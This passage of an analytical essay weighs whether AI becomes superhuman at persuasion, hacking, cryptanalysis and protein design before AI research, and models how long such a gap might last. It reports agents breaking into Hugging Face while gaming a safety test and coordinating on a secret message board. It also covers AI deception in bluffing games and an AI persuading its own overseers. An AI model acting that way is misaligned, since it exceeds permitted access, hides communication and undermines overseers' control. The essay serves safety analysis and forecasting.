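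The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people about UBI. It raised the topic in about 3.4% of conversations and never mentioned it to 40% of the people it was meant to persuade. This was despite Velez and colleagues choosing UBI for its relevance to everyday talk about jobs and money, and paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, the chatbot had raised UBI with only a third of its targets, so the researchers added an economics story to every participant's daily news and suggested financial topics to discuss.

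Even people who heard the argument barely changed their minds. The estimated effect on them was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. In a typical covert conversation, the chatbot devoted about 54 words to UBI, compared with 212 in an open one. Participants whose earlier chats had offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

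Users were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, and would risk losing more customers. Outsiders could also catch the company by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political.

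By these figures, a campaign that got one voter in twenty to have an open conversation would have about as much effect as eight weeks of covert persuasion aimed at everyone (0.05 × 21 ≈ 1 point). Some campaigns reportedly already use AI to text back and forth with voters. But few people start such conversations themselves. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for advice on how to vote.

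Human professionals struggle with the same problem. Velez and colleagues compare their chatbot's small covert effect to the small effect that campaign advertisements have on a candidate's popularity. So AI may already be about as good as professionals at persuading a population, but nothing suggests that it is superhuman. The difficulty of getting people's attention may also be one reason the AI propaganda that Kokotajlo forecast in 2021 was less effective than he feared.

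A shift of 1 point could still decide a close election. Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to have even less effect on more divisive issues. But they deliberately gave their chatbot a restrained instruction, and a company willing to retrain its model might have a larger effect.

### Long manipulations and political power

The UBI chatbot looked for chances to make one argument, whereas a skilled manipulator would choose whom to approach, build trust patiently, and change the story when something went wrong. The closest thing to a test of these skills is a bluffing game in which some players secretly work against the rest.

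The five best AI models score above the best people on SUS-Bench, a test based on a Mafia-style game with more than 250,000 human players, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). The game's makers designed the scale, so the size of that lead depends on what they chose to reward.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an AI podcast, had models play 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret team tries to protect its leader while killing everyone else. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) calculates that GPT-6 Astra would beat Claude Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier, in about 92% of games. In one game, Astra's leader pretended to be an investigator and accused a teammate who had volunteered to be sacrificed. An honest player then confirmed the accusation, so the leader became the most trusted player and won. The results show that models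 are improving rapidly at the game, but not whether they play better than people, because only AIs took part. Patel thinks the models are still limited at long-term strategy.

An AI can win these games without being a good liar, for example by reasoning more carefully than its opponents. Mirakhor (2026) built AmongUs-X, a test covering more than 8,700 games, to separate skill at lying from other reasons for winning. It asks models what they believe at fixed points in each discussion. Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, compared models playing Secret Hitler with simple programs and with human games, and found that the models talked better than they planned. Bauer's tests predate Astra, so that gap may have narrowed. But players in any bluffing game know that somebody is lying to them and have agreed to stay until the end. Someone being manipulated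 in real life may be less suspicious, but can also stop replying or ask a friend for advice.

Nobody has tested whether an AI can gain political power, which takes money, allies and ways to counter opponents as well as persuasion. In the near term, AI persuasion is more likely to give power to people than to AIs. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this power could go to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them, which could decide what their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion might also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

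### Is persuasion already ahead of AI research?

In the strictest sense, superhuman persuasion did come first. AI was beating expert persuaders in text conversations by May 2026 at the latest, whereas in December no AI could replace a team of the world's best AI researchers. An AI that raises three times as much money per conversation as professional fundraisers has a skill that its owner can use to gain influence. So if one-to-one persuasion in text counts as a capability relevant to gaining power, AI research did not come first.

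Someone who expects superhuman AI research to come first could reply that this compares a single conversation with a whole profession. A conversation is more like a single research task, such as tuning a model's settings, and AI agents have beaten people at some of those too. The counterpart of a Superhuman AI Researcher would be an AI that could plan and run a political campaign better than the best strategists. There is no sign of one yet, so by that standard we don't yet know which will come first.

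I find this reply convincing, but it supports only the weaker hypothesis that AI will master all of AI research before it masters all of persuasion. AI's main remaining weakness in research is judgement, which better training might fix. Persuasion also depends on people's time and trust, and a better model doesn't give voters more time to listen. AI could therefore become superhuman at persuading someone in a first conversation years before it can run a superhuman campaign, and become a superhuman researcher in between.

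### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests its models for catastrophic risks. The first version, from late 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and the ability of models to act autonomously. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), drops persuasion and tracks only biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement.

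Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would stop testing models for persuasion and manipulation before releasing them. It would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and look for violations after release, according to I-COM's *OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the update as a sharper focus on the most important risks. Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

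Persuasion meets some of these criteria better than others. Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that it can be measured. Its harm is harder to call immediate or irreversible, because most of the effect fades within months, although a stolen election might be both. The weak results of covert persuasion also somewhat support OpenAI's choice to rely on monitoring.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that persuasion isn't even in the framework's second tier, which covers risks that need more research. Its author thought tracking persuasion was one of the best features of the first version, and one that other companies' frameworks lacked. The critique also rejects the idea of preparing only for dangers that somebody can describe in detail.

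A more basic weakness of terms of service is that they bind customers and not the model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with harmful goals could use persuasion on the people who check it. Those people work with new models before anyone else, so monitoring after release would come too late to protect them. A test before release would cost a few thousand pounds and would at least show how persuasive the model was in a single conversation.

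What OpenAI tracks also affects who would notice which skill came first. The company looks for dangerous skill at AI research before it releases a model, but it could miss a sudden improvement in persuasion until the public was already using the model. This may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its safety framework after Astra came close to the critical threshold for hacking.

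## Which other capabilities arrive together with superhuman coding?

A company that wanted only an automated AI researcher might still build a model that is dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) described Astra, then an unreleased model, as a significant advance in both cybersecurity and agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs code over many steps by itself. If training for one skill usually improves the other, a model's ability to do AI research cannot get far ahead of its ability to hack.

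### Why skills improve together

Software engineers and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Suppose a program sets aside space for a 64-letter name but never checks the name's length. An engineer who notices this adds a check, while an attacker might send a longer name that overwrites whatever the program keeps next in memory. Both have to read unfamiliar code and see what its author overlooked, so practice at fixing software is also practice at finding ways to break into it. The attacker needs further skill to turn the mistake into a working attack.

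Long tasks in different fields also require many of the same abilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on task length, attributes AI's progress to better reasoning, better tool use and greater reliability, none of which is specific to software. Suppose a task has 32 steps and any failure ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task in 19% of its attempts (0.95^32). At 99% per step, it will complete 72%. A small gain in reliability therefore makes an agent much better at both long research projects and long attacks on a company's network.

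Some work becomes coding when people do it through software. A biologist who designs a protein on a computer runs programs, reads their output and changes the inputs. An AI that codes well can do this too, and can write a new program when the existing ones don't suit the problem. Its coding skill doesn't help in this way with the parts of biology done at a laboratory bench.

Knowledge of coding would help an AI with hacking but hardly with biology, whereas better habits should help in almost every field. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found rapid improvement in every field the institute tested, including chemistry and biology. Habits that carry over between fields could explain this, although developers may also have trained their models separately in each field.

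### Hacking

AISI measures hacking much as METR measures coding, by how long each task would take a human expert. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. AISI used METR's results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. At those rates, models could do hacking tasks about six times as long after a year, and software tasks about seven times as long.

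Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the hacking trend predicted. AISI couldn't measure precisely how much better, because the two models solved almost all of its longest tasks. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. AISI got these results while limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a task length.

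AISI also tests models on two simulated company networks, which a model must take over starting with access to part of the system. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks, which has 32 steps, in six of ten attempts. It completed the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts.

These trends don't show that training in coding caused the gains in hacking, because developers could have trained the models on practice attacks, which a program can score. The best evidence that training in coding helped is *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It says Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and attributes the model's hacking skill to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. The text the model was first trained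 on presumably also included a lot about security.

The pattern of improvement supports this explanation, since better planning and persistence would help most with long attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on short puzzles, which involve breaking into a practice system to find hidden text, but calls the improvement on multi-step attacks significant. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a second company's model soon showed similar gains. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says AISI sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress, but AISI put this more tentatively.

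GPT-6 Astra improved on these models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI on a harder test using real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while Sol solved 34. Astra still failed more than 60% of the challenges, and none of these tests compares AI with the best human hackers as directly as the persuasion experiments compared it with champion debaters.

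AISI's simulated networks had no active defences, so a model that can take them over might still fail against a real company. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, while trying to do well on an internal safety test. A very large number of agents took part, so the break-in is better evidence of what they can do together than of how skilled each one is.

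OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. But the automated researcher it announced in September worked at the level of an intern, under human direction. By OpenAI's own standards, AI had advanced further in hacking than in AI research. These standards aren't equivalent, because the hacking level is based on how much harm a model could do, while "intern" refers to the job it could do.

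### Cryptography

Breaking codes combines hacking with mathematics, a field in which AI has already solved famous open problems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found in July using Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other targets a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles data in ten or more rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's safety margin. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

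The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) why some of these findings are easier to check than others. The HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. The AES result is a subtle speedup of an attack that remains impractical, so an expert has to read the theorem even when a computer has checked the proof. Feedback in codebreaking is therefore excellent for complete attacks but poorer for partial ones.

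Bigger results followed in the autumn. In October, an internal Claude model took less than half an hour to find the origin of unexplained numbers in an American encryption standard, as Anthropic describes in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*. The numbers came from an ordinary random number generator, though some people had suspected that they hid a backdoor. In November, Anthropic published new results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some codes meant to resist quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the results did not break current American standards.

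On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so generations of human codebreakers had the chance to find them.

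The two companies are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how much their researchers contributed. But AI has helped find flaws that the world's experts had missed, while people still chose most of the questions in AI research.

### Proteins and chips

In November 2026, OpenAI tested whether general-purpose models could do work that scientists usually give to specialised biology models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how the models designed proteins using reasoning and code. For example, to design a small protein that would stick to part of an immune-system receptor, a model proposed how the two molecules might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes and amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

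GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. A laboratory tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported 19%. The two rates come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

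The models did better when they had an existing protein to improve. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound to their targets. In a computer-scored test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's latest internal model succeeded, compared with 27.8% from the specialised model RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on three-dimensional design. General models have begun to overtake specialised ones at some of the computer work, but their new proteins have not yet been shown to work better in the laboratory.

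Other tests show a similar overlap with coding. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biological safety filters switched off. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model excelled at rebuilding published biological AI tools and running protein-design software. These tasks require some knowledge of biology, but much of the work is programming.

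Chip design is closer still to coding, because engineers describe circuits in code and simulate them before manufacturing them. In 2025, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked. The improvement was small, and the engineers' ordinary design tools would have found the same saving later. Designing a whole chip also involves choices about cost, manufacturing and which AI models the chip will have to run in several years.

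In both fields, better coding speeds up design but barely speeds up the physical stage, so Amdahl's law limits the overall gain. An AI that chose better candidates would need fewer rounds of testing, but it would still have to wait for laboratory results to learn which choices were good.

### Teams of agents

Large software projects require some of the skills of running an organisation, such as dividing up work, tracking progress and combining the results. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude as it translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days.

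GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), one engineer did most of the work with a team's support and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line.

Rewriting a program is unusually easy to organise because the old version already shows what the new one has to do, and an agent can run both and compare them. The head of a company or ministry has no finished version to copy and has to decide what the organisation should be doing. These rewrites show that AI can do a great deal of coordinated work once somebody has settled the goal.

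In the Hugging Face break-in, agents organised themselves. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. METR's investigators counted about 1,200 agents, which would mean nearly 60 messages each on average, though Axios puts the number of agents in the thousands. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers to their test.

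That is more surprising than the coordination in the mathematics projects, where people directed the agents. But skill at running a team of agents may not carry over to running a government. People in an organisation have competing interests, and a leader has to bargain with them, whereas agreement is probably much easier among copies of one model.

### What lags behind

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared the length of tasks that AI could do in several fields, and found similar results for software, contest mathematics and scientific questions. In these fields, the best models succeeded half the time at tasks that take people 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these lengths were doubling every two to six months. When the models had to operate a computer through its screen or web pages, the tasks they could do were 40 to 100 times shorter. The table shows these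 results beside AISI's newer ones.

| Field | How quickly AI improved | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | Task length doubled about every 3 months | METR, up to early 2025 |
| Software | Every 4.2 months | AISI, using METR's results from late 2024 on |
| Hacking | Every 4.7 months | AISI, late 2024 to February 2026 |
| Operating a computer | About as fast as software, but two years behind | METR, up to March 2025 |
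| Driving a car | The time between failures doubled about every 20 months | METR, up to early 2025 |

A skill can lag because it started from a lower level or because it improves more slowly. If AI can only handle tasks 50 times shorter in one skill than in another, that skill is between five and six doublings behind, which is nearly two years at one doubling every four months. Driving improves more slowly, so it keeps falling further behind. Over a year, the length of tasks AI can handle grows eightfold if it doubles every four months, but only by half if it doubles every 20 months.

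Some capabilities may lag behind coding for simple reasons. In one computer-use test, 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* describes the same test, whose tasks took people a median of 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of the tasks, while the best AI systems of the time completed a little over 40%, even though AI could already do much longer coding tasks. Those scores are out of date, and OpenAI says that Astra can now work directly in specialised scientific software.

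Driving may be a better guide to robotics, because a robot also has to act in real time and its mistakes can cause damage. But it is only one example, and Tesla's cars don't run on the language models that write code. Better coding could help engineers build robots faster, but somebody still has to collect data from the physical world and build the machines. Laboratory work has these difficulties too, and its experiments take days or weeks.

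Unwritten knowledge is a problem even for work done entirely on computers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its two-hour tasks would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, not somebody who already knows the project. Most real work draws on past conversations, tacit knowledge or familiar code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that models did much worse on "messier" tasks with less structure. In November 2026, models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

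AI companies can give their models much of this missing context, because their code, experiment records and staff messages are already digital. A diplomat's sense of which officials trust each other is much harder to record. This difference is a reason to expect AI research to come before political strategy. But research taste is also partly unwritten, and better access to a company's files may not be enough to teach it.

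Comparisons between fields may make the group of fast-improving skills look larger than it is, because researchers mostly test the kinds of skills that improve quickly. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train for. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid jobs in the United States, depend mostly on skills that these tests don't cover.

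### AI research first, or a group of software skills?

The evidence suggests that AI is more likely to become superhuman at a group of software skills together than at AI research alone. Coding, hacking, formal mathematics and the computer-based parts of other sciences have all improved quickly together. AI's ability to choose research questions, which it needs to become a Superhuman AI Researcher, has lagged behind these skills. AI will probably be superhuman at coding and much of hacking before it is superhuman at AI research as a whole. It could still master AI research before robotics, laboratory science or long-term political strategy.

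If AI became superhuman at AI research before it gained any other powerful capability, power would at first depend on who controlled the automated researcher. That would be an AI company with a huge stock of chips, so governments would have good reason to focus on a handful of companies and their data centres.

If hacking arrives with coding, people can use AI to gain power before anyone has automated AI research. A thief needs far fewer chips to run a hacking model than a lab needs to develop a new one. AISI found that the best openly downloadable model it tested in 2026 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. The length of the hacking tasks that leading models can do doubles every 4.7 months, so a model that far behind can do tasks about a third to just over half as long. A government may therefore have only a few months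 between discovering a dangerous skill in a closed model and having to defend against anyone who can download a model with the same skill.

Hacking could also change who leads in AI research. A company's best model is a set of files, and a rival that stole them would get the results of years of work. The rival would still need chips to run and improve the model.

Defenders can also use these skills if they get them early enough. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the American government before announcing them, and now plan to replace their own vulnerable systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Until everyone else does the same, anyone who knows the details has an advantage over people who still rely on the old codes, and the two companies gained that advantage while people were still directing their AI research.

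## How long would AI research skill stay ahead of the rest?

If AI became superhuman at AI research only a month before it became superhuman at political strategy, nobody would have time to make use of the lead. If the gap lasted three years, governments would have several chances to act, and the owner of the automated researcher could use it for a long time before anyone had AI with the other skills. The forecasts described earlier allow for a gap of a few months to several years between a superhuman AI researcher and an AI that beats top experts at almost everything. The length depends on how fast automated researchers can improve AI software, and on how much those improvements help with skills that also need chips, laboratories or experience of the world.

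### The standard model

In many economic models of research, each discovery helps with the next but also uses up an easy idea. Applied to AI, such a model tracks software quality, *A*, which is roughly how much useful work AI can do on a fixed number of chips. If *A* doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI. Once AI does all the research, doubling *A* therefore doubles the research workforce.

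The return to research effort, λ, measures how much a larger workforce helps. Doubling the workforce multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^λ, which is less than two if researchers duplicate each other's work. The other number, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Together they give

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or 1.07. Progress speeds up, because each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. If β is 0.75 instead, each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last, so progress slows down.

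Suppose another skill becomes superhuman only when software is 256 times as good as it was when the automated researcher arrived, which takes eight doublings. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better software alone has been doubling the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. The table shows how long eight doublings would take if the first took 4.5 months, and if automation made research ten times as fast from the start.

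| λ and β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First doubling takes 4.5 months | Research starts ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.75 | 1.11 | 53 months | 5 months |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.93 | 29 months | 3 months |
| 1.40 and 1.01 | 0.76 | 17 months | Under 2 months |

The length of the gap depends more on how fast progress is at the start than on whether it accelerates. An AI workforce that slows down with every doubling can still close the gap in five months if it starts fast enough. The gap could therefore be short even without the runaway process that Good imagined, although most of the debate is about whether AI will set off that process.

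### How large are the returns?

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, so researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call *r*. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) both estimate *r* from the history of several fields of AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these estimates with a new one based mostly on how cheaply companies can run a finished model.

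| What the estimate is based on | Central estimate of *r* | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range is entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, AI progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months.

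A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because most versions of the model assume that researchers get in each other's way and λ is at most 1. At 1.40, doubling the workforce makes discoveries come 2.6 times as fast. If λ is 0.6 and *r* stays the same, progress still accelerates, but it takes about three years to become ten times as fast. So even with a reliable estimate of *r*, we wouldn't know how long the gap will last.

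The estimates aren't very reliable either. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, and they argue that the data are too weak to settle the question without experiments. Chips also became much more plentiful over the same years, so some gains that look like better software may have come from more computing power. Chan and colleagues say this would make the true *r* lower than estimated, but that the estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make it higher. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's forecast objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies.

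In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) makes the more basic objection that if *A* measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Nobody knows how many doublings of *A* would produce a superhuman political strategist, and some skills may be unreachable with any number of extra copies.

### Why the gap might be short

Automated researchers would work on general methods, and a better way of learning can improve every skill. In an article on data shortages, Forethought distinguishes between a trained network, which performs badly on unfamiliar tasks, and the learning method that produced it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same learning method, AlphaZero, produced networks that mastered both games. Engineers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control.

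Today's models need 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person ever reads or hears. Forethought expects automated researchers to find methods that learn as efficiently as people do, or better. A lack of data on ordinary jobs would then no longer be much of an obstacle. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the software explosion.

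Companies might refuse to hand over their data. Forethought imagines three firms that each make $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9. But if only two sell, profits rise to $5 and the third firm can take $4 of that, so each firm would rather be the one that doesn't sell. Forethought thinks deals that give a firm exclusive use of the AI trained on its data would usually solve this problem, because a firm that refused would soon face a competitor that had accepted.

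A lack of training data could also slow the automated researchers themselves. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of human explanations and examples, but a method that an AI has just invented won't have any. Forethought thinks an AI could match people at today's research and then fall behind them again as its own discoveries made the human writing obsolete. The AI could deal with this "paradigm tax" by producing its own examples or learning from fewer of them, and Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

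A commenter on the article suspected that research taste requires learning efficiently, since a researcher at a moving frontier always has to learn from a few recent results. If so, AI can't become a superhuman researcher until it learns efficiently. Such an AI would arrive later than Forethought expects but would pick up everything else much more quickly.

### Why it might be long

By learning from recordings of people at work, an AI could become as good as the best diplomats, but to become much better it would have to try things that no diplomat has tried and see what happens. In AI research, it can test new ideas within the data centre. Chan and colleagues point out that in fields such as biology, AI may have to rely on feedback that is slower, noisier and more expensive.

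Suppose a cell experiment takes two weeks. A laboratory can run a thousand at once, but it can use the results of one batch to design the next only 26 times a year, however fast the AI thinks. Elections give a political strategist even fewer chances to learn. Ord warns that performance may level off, even with unlimited computing power, where nobody has a clear way to score an answer.

Data on one-to-one persuasion is quicker to collect. The persuasion experiments implied a cost of £2.80 per conversation, so 100,000 conversations with paid volunteers would cost £280,000, and a company could hold them in a few weeks. The need for real-world data is therefore a good reason to expect a long wait for biology, robotics and strategy, but a poor reason to expect one for a more persuasive chatbot.

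AI research is also slowed by what Ord calls the generation time, which is how long it takes to build a better AI and put it to work on the next one. Chan and colleagues note that a full training run can take three months or more. If automated researchers couldn't shorten that, they would get at most four new generations a year. They could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding ways to train with less computing power. But Ord doubts that anyone can shorten every step indefinitely, and expects progress to settle at a very fast but steady rate before levelling off.

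### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's chips could already support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if an expert-level AI cost as much to run as today's models. But these AI researchers would all share one company's chips. Under the elasticity of substitution that Erdil and Barnett took from manufacturing, even an unlimited workforce could make research only five or six times as fast.

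Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how much this ceiling depends on the elasticity. With a slightly higher value, the ceiling is about 30 times, and with the most favourable estimate from the rest of the economy, it is about 100. Forethought doubts that estimates from factories apply well to AI research, because economists made them where the amount of labour per machine varied only about twofold, and measured the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. AI researchers can also design better experiments, stop bad ones early and test ideas on smaller models.

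Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest models, and those models get bigger as software improves. Forethought answers that training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms have kept improving. It estimated a 10–40% chance that software could improve at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

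Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If labour and chips can easily replace each other, a lab should use many more chips per researcher when chips get cheaper relative to salaries. By this test the elasticity was 2.58, so an enormous workforce could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

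They then repeated the calculation, assuming that experiments have to grow with the largest models. The elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Both results rest on 27 yearly observations and a rough guess that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Whitfill and Wu warn that this guess could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to large models, and the labs know much more about that than outsiders do.

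If a shortage of chips limited the pace of research, AI could still quickly gain the skills it nearly had already, but more distant ones could take years. Suppose research can go no faster than six times today's pace, and β is 0.5. The first doubling would take about three weeks. Once research reaches the limit, the workforce can't make up for ideas getting harder to find, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. AI would gain a skill three doublings away in just over three months, and one eight doublings away in 27 months.

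Chips also limit how many AI researchers a company can run. In October 2026, Tadepalli separated *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much work it does per chip. Suppose a lab has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for AI to do the work of 4,000 more. If the AI learns to do twice as many kinds of task, the lab has to spread the same chips over all of them, so its total effort can't exceed that of 5,000 people until the AI becomes more efficient. But if the AI becomes more efficient without learning new tasks, the tasks it still can't do limit the gain (Amdahl's law).

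A runaway explosion requires the returns for capability and efficiency to both be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both were above 1 in 49% of simulations that varied all the inputs, though Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. The model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so the real limits may be tighter. An AI might therefore be able to do nearly every research task well before a company could afford to run enough copies to transform anything else.

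### Which powers wait for which inputs?

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by how much of the AI industry they automate. In a software explosion, AI improves algorithms and data on existing chips. In the second kind, it also designs better chips, and in a full industrial explosion, it builds the chips, factories and power supply as well. Ord's examples of the time needed to produce a new generation range from seconds for the software around a model to decades for a successor to the light-based process that prints today's finest circuits.

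| What AI automates | Time for one round of improvement | What its owner could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Seconds to months | Hacking, mathematics, persuasion by text, much office work |
| Chip design as well | Years, because factories have to make the new chips | More copies of the same AI, and larger experiments |
| The whole industry | Years to decades at first | Robot workers, large-scale laboratory science, weapons production |

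Software alone could probably give AI the skills that people use through a computer and that AI can practise there. A new chip would make all of these skills cheaper, but it wouldn't provide any information about how cells or voters behave.

Industry matters most for military and economic power. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction. Chan and colleagues are less sure, and say that even AI that is superhuman at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for unusual materials and regulation all take time.

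The longer the gap lasts, the less sense it makes to treat the stock of chips as fixed. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would grow more than threefold in a year and nearly elevenfold in two, even if AI built no factories. A chip shortage could therefore explain a gap of several months better than one of several years. A very long gap is more likely for a skill that needs physical experiments or experience nobody can simulate.

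### What could anyone do with research skill alone?

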